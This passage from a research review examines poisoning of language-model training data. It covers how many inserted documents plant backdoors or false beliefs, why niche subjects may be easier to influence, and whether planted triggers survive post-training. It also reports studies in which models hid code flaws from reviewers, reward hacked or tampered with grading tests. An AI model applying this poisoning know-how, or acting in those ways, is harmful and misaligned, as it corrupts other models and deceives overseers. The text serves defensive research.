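A backdoor probably also lasts longer than a fact or a book passage because its trigger has almost no competition from clean text. The table supports this only weakly, because test questions were also hardly diluted in the short runs. The clearest sign of a difference is that the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model showed dilution over a range of data that partly overlaps with that of the backdoor experiment. But the Hubble runs used different data and measures, and mostly fewer insertions.

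The type of clean data can matter more than the amount, at least in fine-tuning. Clarke and colleagues also ran their German experiment with the training set fixed at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. When 30 percent of the examples were poisoned, the model responded in German to 58.7 percent of prompts containing the trigger name, but it never did so when none or all of them were. These results contradict the strict claim that a larger poisoned share always has a larger effect.

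They found the same pattern with visible content. After fine-tuning on 600 answers that gave obsolete bird names, Qwen3-8B answered general questions in a nineteenth-century manner 8.1 percent of the time when the prompt contained the name used in the training prompts. Adding 20,000 answers with current bird names, to prompts containing other names, raised the rate to 71.9 percent. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. Another model, Gemma 3 4B, answered in this manner only 7.7 percent of the time after training on an equally large set with 100 poisoned examples. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. The formulas above are therefore too simple, because $N$ counts all clean text equally, whether it opposes an insertion, sharpens it or does neither.

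#### Thresholds and graded measures

Some of the disagreement comes from how many copies each study tested. At 256 copies, the loss test separated inserted from omitted texts almost perfectly even in the 1-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens. Copies of a text were then nearly 2 billion tokens apart on average, farther apart than the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest run. A study that tested only about 250 copies, and checked only whether the model had retained anything, would have found no sign of dilution in the Hubble models either. Dilution shows up at 16 or 64 copies, where the test's scores are between chance and perfect separation.

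This range depends on the test. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, memorisation was detectable from the loss at 4 copies, but only from 16 copies with a test that required the exact continuation. An all-or-nothing measure can hide dilution above its threshold and exaggerate it close to the threshold. But Souly and colleagues also published graded curves, which show no disadvantage for the larger models with 250 documents, so the coarse measure explains only part of the difference.

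### General damage follows the share

Poisoned data can also make a model worse at ordinary text, and this damage needs separating from both memorisation and attack success. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* reports experiments with models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison was either random text or a switch into French after a trigger, at shares well above those in most attack studies. Each poisoned model had a clean twin with the same size, token budget and training schedule. With $\varepsilon$ as the poisoned share of tokens, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly

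$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. This is odd, because a simple argument gives 2. A small share of poison $\varepsilon$ shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The loss on clean data is flat to first order at its minimum, so the shift should raise it in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, and halving the share should cut the damage to a quarter.

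The proposed explanation is that much of the useful signal lies in rare, extreme examples. The theory solves a simplified regression problem in which the learner limits the influence of such examples, and it finds two different laws. Where clean data is scarce, most features receive no poison at all, but a feature that does has too few clean examples to outweigh it. Lowering the share makes such accidents rarer without making them milder. Where clean data is ample, every feature receives a little poison, and the clean examples dilute it everywhere. After the best choice of limit, the exponents are

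$$a_{\text{scarce}}=\frac{q}{q+2},\qquad a_{\text{ample}}=2-\frac{2}{q}$$

where a smaller $q$ means that extreme examples are more common. For $q=2$, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage tenfold in the scarce case and a hundredfold in the ample one.

The link from this regression problem to language models depends on unproved assumptions, and further experiments are needed before extending the fitted law to shares as small as 0.00016 percent. At that share, equivalent to 250 documents in 260 billion tokens, the general damage is likely to be far too small to notice.

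### An experiment that would decide

An experiment to separate count from share would have to vary the number of insertions and the amount of clean data independently, over a much wider range than any of these studies did. One could train 1-billion-parameter models on 20, 100, 500 and 2,000 billion tokens, doubling the number of insertions from about 8 to 1,000. Each corpus should contain ordinary facts, test questions and a harmless backdoor, so that differences between these three types cannot come from the training settings. The batch size and the shape of the learning-rate schedule should stay the same, and the insertions should be spread evenly until the end of training.

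The researchers would then plot a graded measure of retention for each kind of insertion, first against $k$ and then against $k/N$. If the curves for the four corpora coincide in the first plot, retention depends on the number of insertions; if they coincide in the second, it depends on their share of the data. If the crude model above is right, the curves should coincide in the first plot for the shorter runs and in the second for the longer ones. Repeating the runs with a model several times larger would give $c$ as well as $b$, and show whether the change from count to share comes at the same number of tokens per parameter.

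The public Hubble models allow a less expensive first step. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is 0.16 copies per billion, and 64 copies in 500 billion is 0.13 per billion. A text with 64 copies in the larger corpus should therefore leave slightly less of a trace than one with 16 in the smaller under the share claim, but far more under the count claim.

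## Why niche subjects may be easier to influence

A niche subject is one that few documents in the training data cover. If somebody adds 250 documents about an obscure beetle, other documents about the beetle can directly weaken what the model learns from them, because they affect its answers to the same prompts. Most of the corpus is unrelated text, such as recipes and court rulings, which can weaken it only indirectly, through interference. If documents on the same subject matter more than the rest of the corpus, an insertion's share of the text on its subject should predict its influence better than its share of the whole corpus.

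### Share within the subject

Suppose that $k$ inserted documents give one answer to a question. Of the $m$ other documents on the subject, a fraction $q$ give a different answer, and the rest don't touch on the question. If the model has only these two answers to choose between and gives the inserted one a probability of $p$, its total loss on the answers is

$$-k\ln p-qm\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest at

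$$p=\frac{k}{k+qm}$$

The result doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. Suppose every other document on the subject gives the competing answer, so $q=1$. With 250 insertions and 300 other documents, $p$ is about 45 percent. With 250 insertions and three million other documents, it is about 0.008 percent, even if the insertions make up the same share of the corpus in both cases.

The fraction $q$ can matter as much as $m$. If only 30 of the 300 documents on the obscure subject address the question, $p$ rises to 89 percent. A question can also be niche when its subject is famous. Three million documents may mention a famous singer, but if only 40 of them name the singer's primary school, 250 documents naming a different school would make $p$ 86 percent.

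*Nightshade* (2023) made an early form of this argument about text-to-image models. Each concept accounts for only a small part of the training set, about 0.1 percent for "dog" and 0.04 percent for "fantasy", and an attacker who wants to change one concept competes only with that part. The paper calls this concept sparsity. Such an attacker needs far fewer images than the millions it would take to poison even 1 percent of the whole training set, a number that had seemed to rule out ordinary attackers.

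The formula assumes that the model has learned from every document and gives them all equal weight, but real models don't simply count how often each answer appears. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes training sets in which every problem occurs exactly twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that matched frequencies would prefer the correct answer half the time. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer 59.0 percent of the time, while models with 3.5 to 26 million did no better than chance. The paper's explanation is that correct answers share a pattern, which makes them easier to compress than unrelated errors. This advantage probably gives little protection on niche subjects, because a model can't work out from a general rule when a particular village got its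 first bridge, and insertions that all give the same wrong year are consistent with one another.

### Too rare to learn

Models learn rare facts badly, even though few documents contradict them, so a lack of competing documents is not enough to make a model learn a claim. The standard evidence is from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, they took thousands of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000.

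People who could consult background text were most accurate on the rarer questions, so those questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

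Those models are several generations old, but the problem persists. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) tested a system that finds a related document in the model's own pretraining data and gives it to the model along with the question. This substantially improved answers to questions covered by only a few pretraining documents. The model had evidently not learned enough from those documents during training to answer well without them.

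An insertion therefore has to meet two conditions. There must be enough copies or paraphrases for the model to retain the claim at all, and enough to compete with whatever else the data contains on the question. If $k_0$ is the number needed when nothing contradicts the claim, then for the inserted answer to become the more likely one, roughly

$$k\gtrsim\max(k_0,\;qm)$$

The models in Chang and colleagues' study lost most of what they gained from invented facts, even though nothing in the data contradicted those facts, so $k_0$ can be well above one. The table applies the two conditions to three cases, assuming that $k_0$ is between 3 and 250 and $q=1$.

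| Case | Insertions | Competing documents | Share within the subject | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fact, hardly ever mentioned | 3 | 0 | 100% | The model forgets it |
| Obscure subject, cluster of insertions | 250 | 300 | 45% | The two answers are almost equally likely |
| Famous subject | 250 | 3,000,000 | 0.008% | The usual answer prevails |

A high share of the documents on a subject doesn't help if the model never retains the claim. But once there are enough false documents for the model to retain it, they benefit from the model's poor learning of rare facts. With 10 true documents on a question, BLOOM usually couldn't answer correctly, so 250 false ones would have had little established knowledge to displace. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the document count, 250 documents correspond to about 39 percent accuracy on Kandpal and colleagues' curve. Documents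 that all state the claim directly might do better, because only 60 percent of the documents Kandpal and colleagues counted were relevant to the question in a hand-checked sample.

Once $qm$ is below $k_0$, making the subject more obscure doesn't further reduce the number of insertions needed.

Adding more web text may not correct the imbalance. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same questions across five training collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a question with little coverage in one collection usually has little in the others. A larger corpus will add many more documents on a famous subject, but perhaps none on a subject with only 300 pages written about it, so dilution may protect the famous subject much better than the niche one.

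### Claims that earlier training contradicts

The experiment closest to a test of this argument is by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to believe 24 false claims, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They sorted the claims into four groups by how strongly the model's existing knowledge opposes them:

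- **Events after the model's training data ends**, which nothing in the data contradicts.
- **Earlier events**, such as a golfer's supposed refusal to join a new league, which contradict some of the data but no basic knowledge.
- **Subtle technical falsehoods**, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.
- **Egregious falsehoods**, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

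The fine-tuned models used most of the claims in the first three groups as ordinary knowledge. The models applied these claims in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from them, and defended them in a debate against another model. The egregious claims were more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

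Claims that were already plausible to the model also needed fewer documents. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, the models answered simple questions in line with the subtle falsehoods and the false earlier events, while belief in the egregious claims kept rising with more documents. The researchers also measured how likely the original model was to choose the false answer in a multiple-choice question. On most of their measures, this likelihood explained nearly 60 percent of the variation in how well the claims took hold.

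These results support the idea that an insertion succeeds more easily when little in the earlier data opposes it. But they don't isolate the effect of coverage, because the groups differ in plausibility rather than in a measured number of documents. For example, the inverse cube law conflicts with a vast number of physics texts, but also with everything the model can work out about orbits. A claim about a subject with only 20 documents could be equally absurd. The claims about later events are also a weak test, because Slocum and colleagues made them by denying surprising events that had happened, so the original model already favoured the false version.

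The figure of 250 documents may be too low for beliefs. Souly and colleagues needed about 420,000 tokens of text to plant a backdoor, whereas Slocum and colleagues needed 1 to 5 million to change what a model believed. Fine-tuning a finished assistant differs too much from pretraining for a direct comparison, but changing a belief on a niche subject may well take thousands of documents.

Some of the success may not depend on the subject. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents each, with a different false fact for each copy. When asked whether various things were real or fictional, including a made-up mineral and river, the fine-tuned models were worse at telling the difference than before. Training on thousands of documents about something false may therefore make a model more credulous in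 general, which would make an implanted claim look stronger regardless of the balance of documents on its subject.

### Surprising words spread further

A model's limited knowledge of a subject may also affect which prompts an insertion influences. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, wrote 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords naming a colour, place, job or food. While a model trained on other material, they inserted each text separately, replacing one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They then tested the model on unrelated prompts with the same theme. After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, the model began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

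They call this priming and measure it by how much the keyword's probability rises across the unrelated prompts:

$$S_{\text{prime}}=\mathbb{E}_{j}\left[\frac{\Pr_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid T_j)}{\Pr_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid T_j)}\right]$$

where $T_j$ is one of the test prompts. For a given keyword and model, the probabilities before training are the same for all 110 texts that use it, so differences in the score must come from the texts.

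The best predictor of priming was how probable the model found the keyword in context before training on the text. Texts caused priming when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher. The threshold was similar in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. The pattern was already visible after three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart. To check that surprise was the cause, the researchers added intermediate steps to the 48 texts with the strongest effects, which made the keyword less surprising. Median priming fell by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by about 50 percent in Gemma and Llama, which still learned the original texts.

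Niche subjects might be easier to influence because the model has learned little about them. If it has no information about a village, it spreads its probability over thousands of possible founders, so almost any name has a low probability. By Sun and colleagues' rule, a document naming the founder should affect unrelated answers more than a document on a familiar subject would. But a word can also be improbable because the model has learned the subject well and predicts a different word. Keyword probability doesn't distinguish these two cases, and the 1,320 texts ranged from true statements to randomly shuffled words.

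The examples count partly against the within-subject argument. Training data contains a great deal about the colours of sand and skin, and the model had answered such prompts with high certainty, yet training on an unrelated text changed its answers. But the dose was extreme, since the text made up an eighth of each batch, while a document of ordinary length makes up less than a thousandth of a typical pretraining batch.

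### Does coverage protect a subject?

Medicine is the field where people worry most about planted falsehoods. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment that Alber, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They put false medical information into a popular training dataset, and even a small share of the dataset was enough to produce models that could endanger patients. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team did the work, told NYU Langone that language models rely heavily on unverified training data. Medicine includes both rare syndromes and subjects such as diabetes, which have an enormous amount of text on the web. The result would therefore support the niche argument only if models learned the false claims more readily for conditions with little correct text than for common ones.

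Small insertions can also influence how models treat famous subjects. Graf and colleagues shifted models' preferences between pairs of well-known companies with text that made up at most 0.1 percent of the training tokens. Such a preference may be easier to change than a fact, because the web contains praise and criticism of both companies and no settled answer. In the formula, $q$ may be small even though $m$ is huge.

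The Hubble models memorised popular and obscure books almost equally well. Wei and colleagues had expected a bigger advantage for popular books, because they hypothesised that related text elsewhere in the corpus helps a model to memorise a passage. The result is less direct evidence against the niche argument than it might seem, because that argument is about which of two conflicting answers a model gives. The test measured how well a model retains wording, and no other document contradicts a passage from a novel. The result does suggest that obscurity alone does little to make a text memorable.

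Backdoors don't fit the argument well, since clean examples of the same task may strengthen them. Clarke and colleagues found this even in a small image classifier. They trained it on 500 images of digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the wrong label, 7, along with correctly labelled digits from other classes. The classifier then labelled 9.8 percent of patched test images from those other classes as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 percent. A formula that weighs insertions against other documents on the same subject would predict the opposite, because it applies only when both sets of documents answer the same prompts, and the patch made the prompts different.

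It is also unclear how much thin coverage matters in languages with little text online. Suppose that 250 insertions in a small language concern a subject with 300 other documents in that language and three million in English. The insertions may compete with only the 300 documents or with the English ones too, depending on how much the model uses English text to answer in the small language. Thin coverage in one language may therefore matter a great deal for local subjects with no English coverage, and much less for subjects that English text covers well. Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, a multilingual model, only in English and did not examine whether knowledge carries over between languages. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) addresses a related question, but it studies bias towards a dialect's speakers rather than false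 beliefs about thinly covered subjects.

### Invented claims that chatbots have repeated

Two real cases seem to show how easily nonsense on an obscure subject gets into chatbots. Only one of them clearly involves training.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" describes no real technique. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly arose when a scan of scientific texts from the 1950s merged unrelated words. A mistranslation between Farsi and English then brought it into papers in 2017 and 2019. According to the ADM+S Centre, Australian researchers gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers told Freethink that the phrase probably reached GPT-3 through Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

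GPT-3 completed the text without looking anything up, so this is evidence about training. It fits the niche argument, since before anyone noticed the error, few documents can have warned that the technique doesn't exist. However, nobody planted the phrase, and without a count of the documents that contained it, the case can't show how few are enough. The prompts also came from the papers themselves, so the test shows that GPT-3 had memorised the wording, not that it would describe the technique as real. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2 and trained on different data, and either difference could explain why only GPT-3 reproduced the phrase.

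Bixonimania is a disease that the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues invented to test AI systems. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that they uploaded two fake studies in 2024 and that chatbots soon treated the disease as real. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, ChatGPT might suggest bixonimania as a possible cause when a user described sore, itchy eyes. The speed suggests that the chatbots found the studies through live web search, because a new document can affect a model's parameters only after the next round of training. Neither account establishes how the studies reached the chatbots, so the case isn't evidence about training.

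The distinction matters because a single document can be enough to mislead a system that reads it while answering. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI systems that search for sources and write reports. Without misleading documents, none reached the false conclusions the researchers were looking for. With one misleading document among the sources, the systems reached the false conclusion in 54.7 percent of cases on average, and with five, in 58.3 percent. The effect of training documents does not depend on their number in this way. Plausibility still seems to matter for text that a system reads while answering, since *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) found that less plausible claims were harder to implant in groups of AI agents that exchange messages.

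Claims in a prompt also have a visible source. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to treat whatever appeared in a special field of its prompt as true. When the field described invented events from after the model's training data ended, the model tended to cite the prompt instead of stating the claim as its own knowledge, because it had no prior knowledge of the events. Models that had learned the same kind of claim from training documents did so less. A lack of prior knowledge may make a model more cautious about a claim in its prompt, but a claim learned in training has no label showing its source.

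### Shown and inferred

No published experiment seems to have kept a set of insertions fixed while varying the number of other documents on their subject. Slocum and colleagues' results are good evidence that false claims are easier to implant in a model when they don't contradict what it has already learned. Kandpal and colleagues' results show that models learn less about subjects with fewer documents. Together, these findings make it likely that niche subjects are easier to influence, provided there are enough insertions for the model to learn the claim, but the link between the two findings is inferred. The claim that 250 documents would nearly balance 300 is based only on arithmetic.

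Researchers could use fictional towns to test directly whether niche subjects are easier to influence. They could write 0, 300, 3,000 or 30,000 background documents about each town, all giving the same founding date, and then add between 10 and 3,000 documents giving a different date. If the outcome depends on the share of a town's documents that give the new date, towns with the same share should produce similar results, except where there are too few insertions for the model to learn the new date at all. A second set of towns, whose background documents never mention the founding date, would show whether text about a subject makes the model harder to influence even when it doesn't address the disputed fact.

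## Whether implanted behaviour survives later training

Text inserted into pretraining data affects most users only if its effect survives post-training. The evidence on whether it does looks contradictory, partly because experimenters have planted quite different things.

### Four things a model can retain

The table separates four kinds of retained content. Its last column is reasoning about typical post-training data, not a measurement.

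| What is retained | Example | Usual test | What post-training data contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string | A passage the model can recite | Give the opening, compare the rest | Rarely the passage, sometimes refusals to recite |
| A fact | A false opening year for a bridge | Ask questions about it | Rarely anything on the subject |
| A conditional behaviour | Switching to German after a cue | Compare prompts with and without the cue | Almost never the cue |
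| A general preference | Favouring one car maker | Average over many ordinary prompts | Many examples that call for similar judgements |

The four overlap. Suppose that training documents say AI systems answer in German whenever a certain word appears. A model that learns this has learned a fact about AI systems. If it also does so itself, it has a conditional behaviour. If its response is always the same sentence, it may have retained little more than a string tied to a cue.

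### From a stated rule to an action

A document can influence what a model does without containing any example of the behaviour. The main evidence comes from synthetic document fine-tuning, the method Slocum and colleagues used to implant false claims. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. One model writes tens of thousands of varied documents that treat a claim as true, and researchers train another model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

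In one test, Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents containing the false claim that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a certain kind of comment. They then instructed the model to hide flaws in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes added the comment, although its instructions didn't mention such comments. Yet when shown both the claim and the truth and asked which was right, it almost always identified the claim as false. As with the false law of gravity in the previous section, the model acted on a claim that it rejected when questioned, so testing only its stated beliefs would miss the effect. Putting the claim in the prompt had the same effect, so this behaviour did not require training.

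A likely explanation is that training on the documents raises the probability of text that fits the claim, in many wordings and settings, and post-training then teaches the model to respond as an assistant, drawing on what it has learned. When a prompt describes the situation the claim is about, the model is then more likely to respond in ways that fit the claim, including by taking actions. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the relevant information comes from training rather than the prompt.

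Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents can also shift a model's general tendency to reward hack, which means to get a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They wrote one set of documents in which Anthropic's model Claude often does this and another in which it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations. In the largest of a series of models, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and the second lowered it to 3.5 percent.

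The first set also raised the share of responses in which the model's written reasoning aimed at reward, from 0.5 to 7.3 percent, with larger increases in larger models. The second set raised it too, to 2.2 percent. Hu, Wright and colleagues think this is because some of its documents also discuss how to maximise reward. Each set contained roughly 90 to 150 million tokens, far more than a small insertion.

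Training documents can also affect what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values after the same fine-tuning.

### Two experiments from 2024

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can outlast safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code when a cue was present, then gave them safety training. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, the backdoor remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration the models inserted slightly more flaws afterwards,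 which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a result of the models becoming more capable.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data. They found that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that a model has learned thoroughly, but they did not test whether a sparse insertion in pretraining data would produce such a backdoor.

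Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test insertions in pretraining data. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They planted each of four behaviours in separate models:

- producing gibberish after a trigger
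- repeating the prompt after a trigger
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger
- favouring one product over another, or giving a false answer to a factual comparison, with no trigger

All but the third had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish persisted even when only 0.001 percent of the tokens were poisoned.

The models poisoned to comply with harmful requests gave no more unsafe answers than clean models did, although the trigger often made their output incoherent. Zhang and colleagues note that these models had only 5 percent of the usual amount of pretraining and may have been unable to give a coherent harmful answer. The attack may therefore have failed more because the models were weak than because safety training was effective. Larger models were more prone to repeat their prompts, but model size did not clearly explain the results for the other behaviours.

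### A planted action in finished agents

Hu and colleagues saw no effect from inserting 250 documents but had more success with larger insertions. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. About 500,000 documents, or 0.1 percent of the data, were poisoned and meant to make the models take a harmful action after a cue. The researchers then used clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer.

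The next table gives the results for a cue that can occur naturally in users' requests. The middle columns show the percentage of prompts on which the action appeared at least once in 32 attempts. The last column counts every attempt separately. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts, at the end |
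|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |

The rates rose during supervised fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data was clean. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the models learning the conversation format used in the test, which they had not learned in pretraining and which allowed the association from pretraining to show up in their behaviour. A low rate in a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that it has retained nothing.

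A second, rarer cue was much less effective, reaching 2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 percent in the three finished agents. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed. The largest model's rate ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 percent for the rarer cue, and the smallest model's ranged from 0.5 to 30.6 percent for the more common one.

The effect nearly vanished with fewer documents. In single runs of the largest model, the rarer cue triggered the action on 8 of 1,000 test prompts (0.8 percent) with 50,000 documents and on 14 (1.4 percent) with 2,500. That difference is too small to suggest that fewer documents work better. The action never appeared on the same tasks without the cue, so these few cases were probably due to the poison.

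Average attack success rose with model size when documents stating the rule made up 0.1 percent of the training data, but not in the runs with fewer documents. Hu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it rises in every configuration. With 50,000 documents and about 25 training tokens per parameter, the rarer cue worked on 0.6 percent of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8 percent in the middle one and 0.8 percent in the largest. The middle model's rate is more than twice the highest that a model of its size reached in any run with 500,000 documents in a larger corpus. These single runs can't establish a different trend, but they show that the effect of model size is uncertain outside the main experiment.

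#### Stating the rule or demonstrating it

The figures above come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also trained models on example conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, but these were far less effective. In the largest finished agent, the more common cue succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts after training on stated rules and 3.2 percent after training on demonstrations. For the rarer cue, the figures were 10.5 and 0.0 percent.

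They suggest, without testing this, that clean conversations easily overwrite the pattern of response that demonstrations teach but don't correct a stated rule, which becomes part of the model's information about the world. A simpler possibility is that the models tied the behaviour to the demonstrations' conversation layouts, which differed from the one the agents learned later. But unfamiliar layouts don't always prevent a behaviour from persisting, because Zhang and colleagues' poisoned documents were also conversations in unfamiliar layouts, and most of their behaviours persisted.

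The planted action was also a fixed string, so the finished agents may have retained only a link between a cue and a string, which would be much simpler to learn than a belief. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that requires more than reproducing a memorised string would last as well. The documents about reward hacking are better evidence that statements alone can change behaviour, because they contained nothing for the model to copy.

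### Which stage removes more

Zhan and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in three programming agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. This made the backdoor work on every test prompt. They then tracked it through further training on clean data. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Parameters | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
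|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. Each test used 100 prompts, so each change in the last column represents a single prompt. In a second test with the cue placed elsewhere, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues say it is not settled what causes such increases or whether they can be reproduced. They also cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), where reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but left a backdoor's success rate essentially unchanged.

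The rates show no steady trend with model size. However, the largest model is a poor test of the effect of size because planting the backdoor damaged it. It solved 33.7 percent of a set of software tasks before the backdoor was planted and 6.7 percent after.

The models trained on documents about reward hacking showed a similar difference between the two kinds of post-training. Realistic post-training of either kind removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, such as attempts to tamper with the tests that graded the model's code. Weaker effects, such as telling users what they want to hear, survived more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

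Hu, Wright and colleagues think this is because supervised fine-tuning uses answers written elsewhere, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own. This could also explain what happens to a backdoor. If the cue never comes up during reinforcement learning, the model doesn't produce the planted action, so training has no chance to penalise it. But the clean fine-tuning examples don't contain the cue either, so this reasoning doesn't explain why training on them removes so much of the backdoor. Perhaps fine-tuning changes the parameters more. Nobody has tested either idea directly.

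A tendency may also survive without being visible, and still affect what a model learns next. In a further experiment, Hu, Wright and colleagues fine-tuned models to be helpful, including some that had earlier been trained on documents describing Claude as a reward hacker. After this fine-tuning, the models showed very little reward-seeking in ordinary tests. The researchers then trained them in an artificial environment that rewarded hacking. All of the models learned to hack, but those that had been trained on the documents became much more reward-seeking than the others.

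### Preferences between companies

Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite effect of model size. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short passages favouring one well-known company over a competitor. To test for a preference, they compared the probabilities the models gave to two sentences that were identical except for swapped company names. A score of 50 percent means no preference. The table shows how far poisoning 0.1 percent of the tokens moved the score from that of a clean model of the same size, averaged over three pairs of companies.

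| Parameters | Shift after pretraining (points) | Shift after clean fine-tuning (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The largest model kept less of the preference after fine-tuning, even though the larger models had learned it at least as well. Poisoning only 0.001 percent of the training data moved the pretrained score by 11.2 points in the largest model and 3.0 in the smallest. The larger models also trained on more poisoned text, because the number of training tokens grew with model size. At a 0.1 percent share, the largest model trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens and the smallest on about 2.6 million.

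The scores are based on 20 test items for each pair of companies, so the difference between the two largest models probably means little. Graf and colleagues also switched test formats, using the format of each model's poisoned passages after pretraining and a conversation format after fine-tuning. Some of the drop may come from this switch, but it can't easily explain why larger models lost more, since it applied to models of every size.

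#### Preferences that lasted

General preferences don't always fade. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent bias after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of companies from that study. In the strongest case, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that varied in its text about AI. For some models, about 1 percent of the data was synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations. The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible actions, one of them harmful.

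The pretrained model chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time without the added documents and 9 percent with them. On questions about situations for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the rates were 34 percent without the documents and 9 percent with them when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

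Documents about badly behaved AI systems did not have a lasting effect of this kind. They raised the pretrained model's harmful rate from 45 to 51 percent, but after post-training its rate was lower than that of the model without added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned more about a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, but they did not test this. The good tendency lasted, but apparently not because post-training reinforced it, since the harmful rate of the model with the good documents rose slightly during that stage. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to safety examples that dealt mainly with misuse by people rather than with deception or power-seeking by AI.

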